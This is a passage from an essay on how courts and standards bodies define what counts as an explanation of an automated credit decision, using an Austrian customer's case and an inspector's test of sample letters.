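All this may show that institutions manage without a definition. The European judges named a purpose, gave one example of what might help and one of what isn't enough, and left later cases to national courts. People often apply words this way, by comparing new cases with old ones. Capone and Bertolaso expected procedures of this kind, worked out separately for each sector.

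On the other reading, institutions define explanation piece by piece. The judges require that a person can understand which data a company used and how, and a letter can fail to meet that condition. Taylor also sets conditions for a satisfactory explanation, although she says she needs no full theory. NIST begins by saying what an explanation supplies.

I think the second reading better describes what the institutions produced, and the first better describes how they got there. The Austrian customer's experience is evidence that a vague requirement isn't enough. She won in 2019 but couldn't get the ruling enforced because the authorities disagreed about what it required, so the requirement had to be spelled out further. But the define-first view says the definition should come before the requirement, and here the requirement came first. The judges could say what a company owes a refused customer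 partly because they had a particular refusal, the company's reply and an expert's list in front of them.

A definition in the 2016 regulation might have spared her the wait. But it might also have focused on the wrong thing, such as the algorithm itself, as Ehsan and Riedl would warn. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how well lawmakers could have predicted what people would need.

An inspector with the judges' test and a few sample letters could already pass the letter that shows the applicant her points and reject the two-year rule. The attribution against the average would be harder to judge, because she would have to decide whether a comparison the software never made can show how the lender *used* the applicant's data. To decide this, she would need a more exact account of "used", but not of "explanation".
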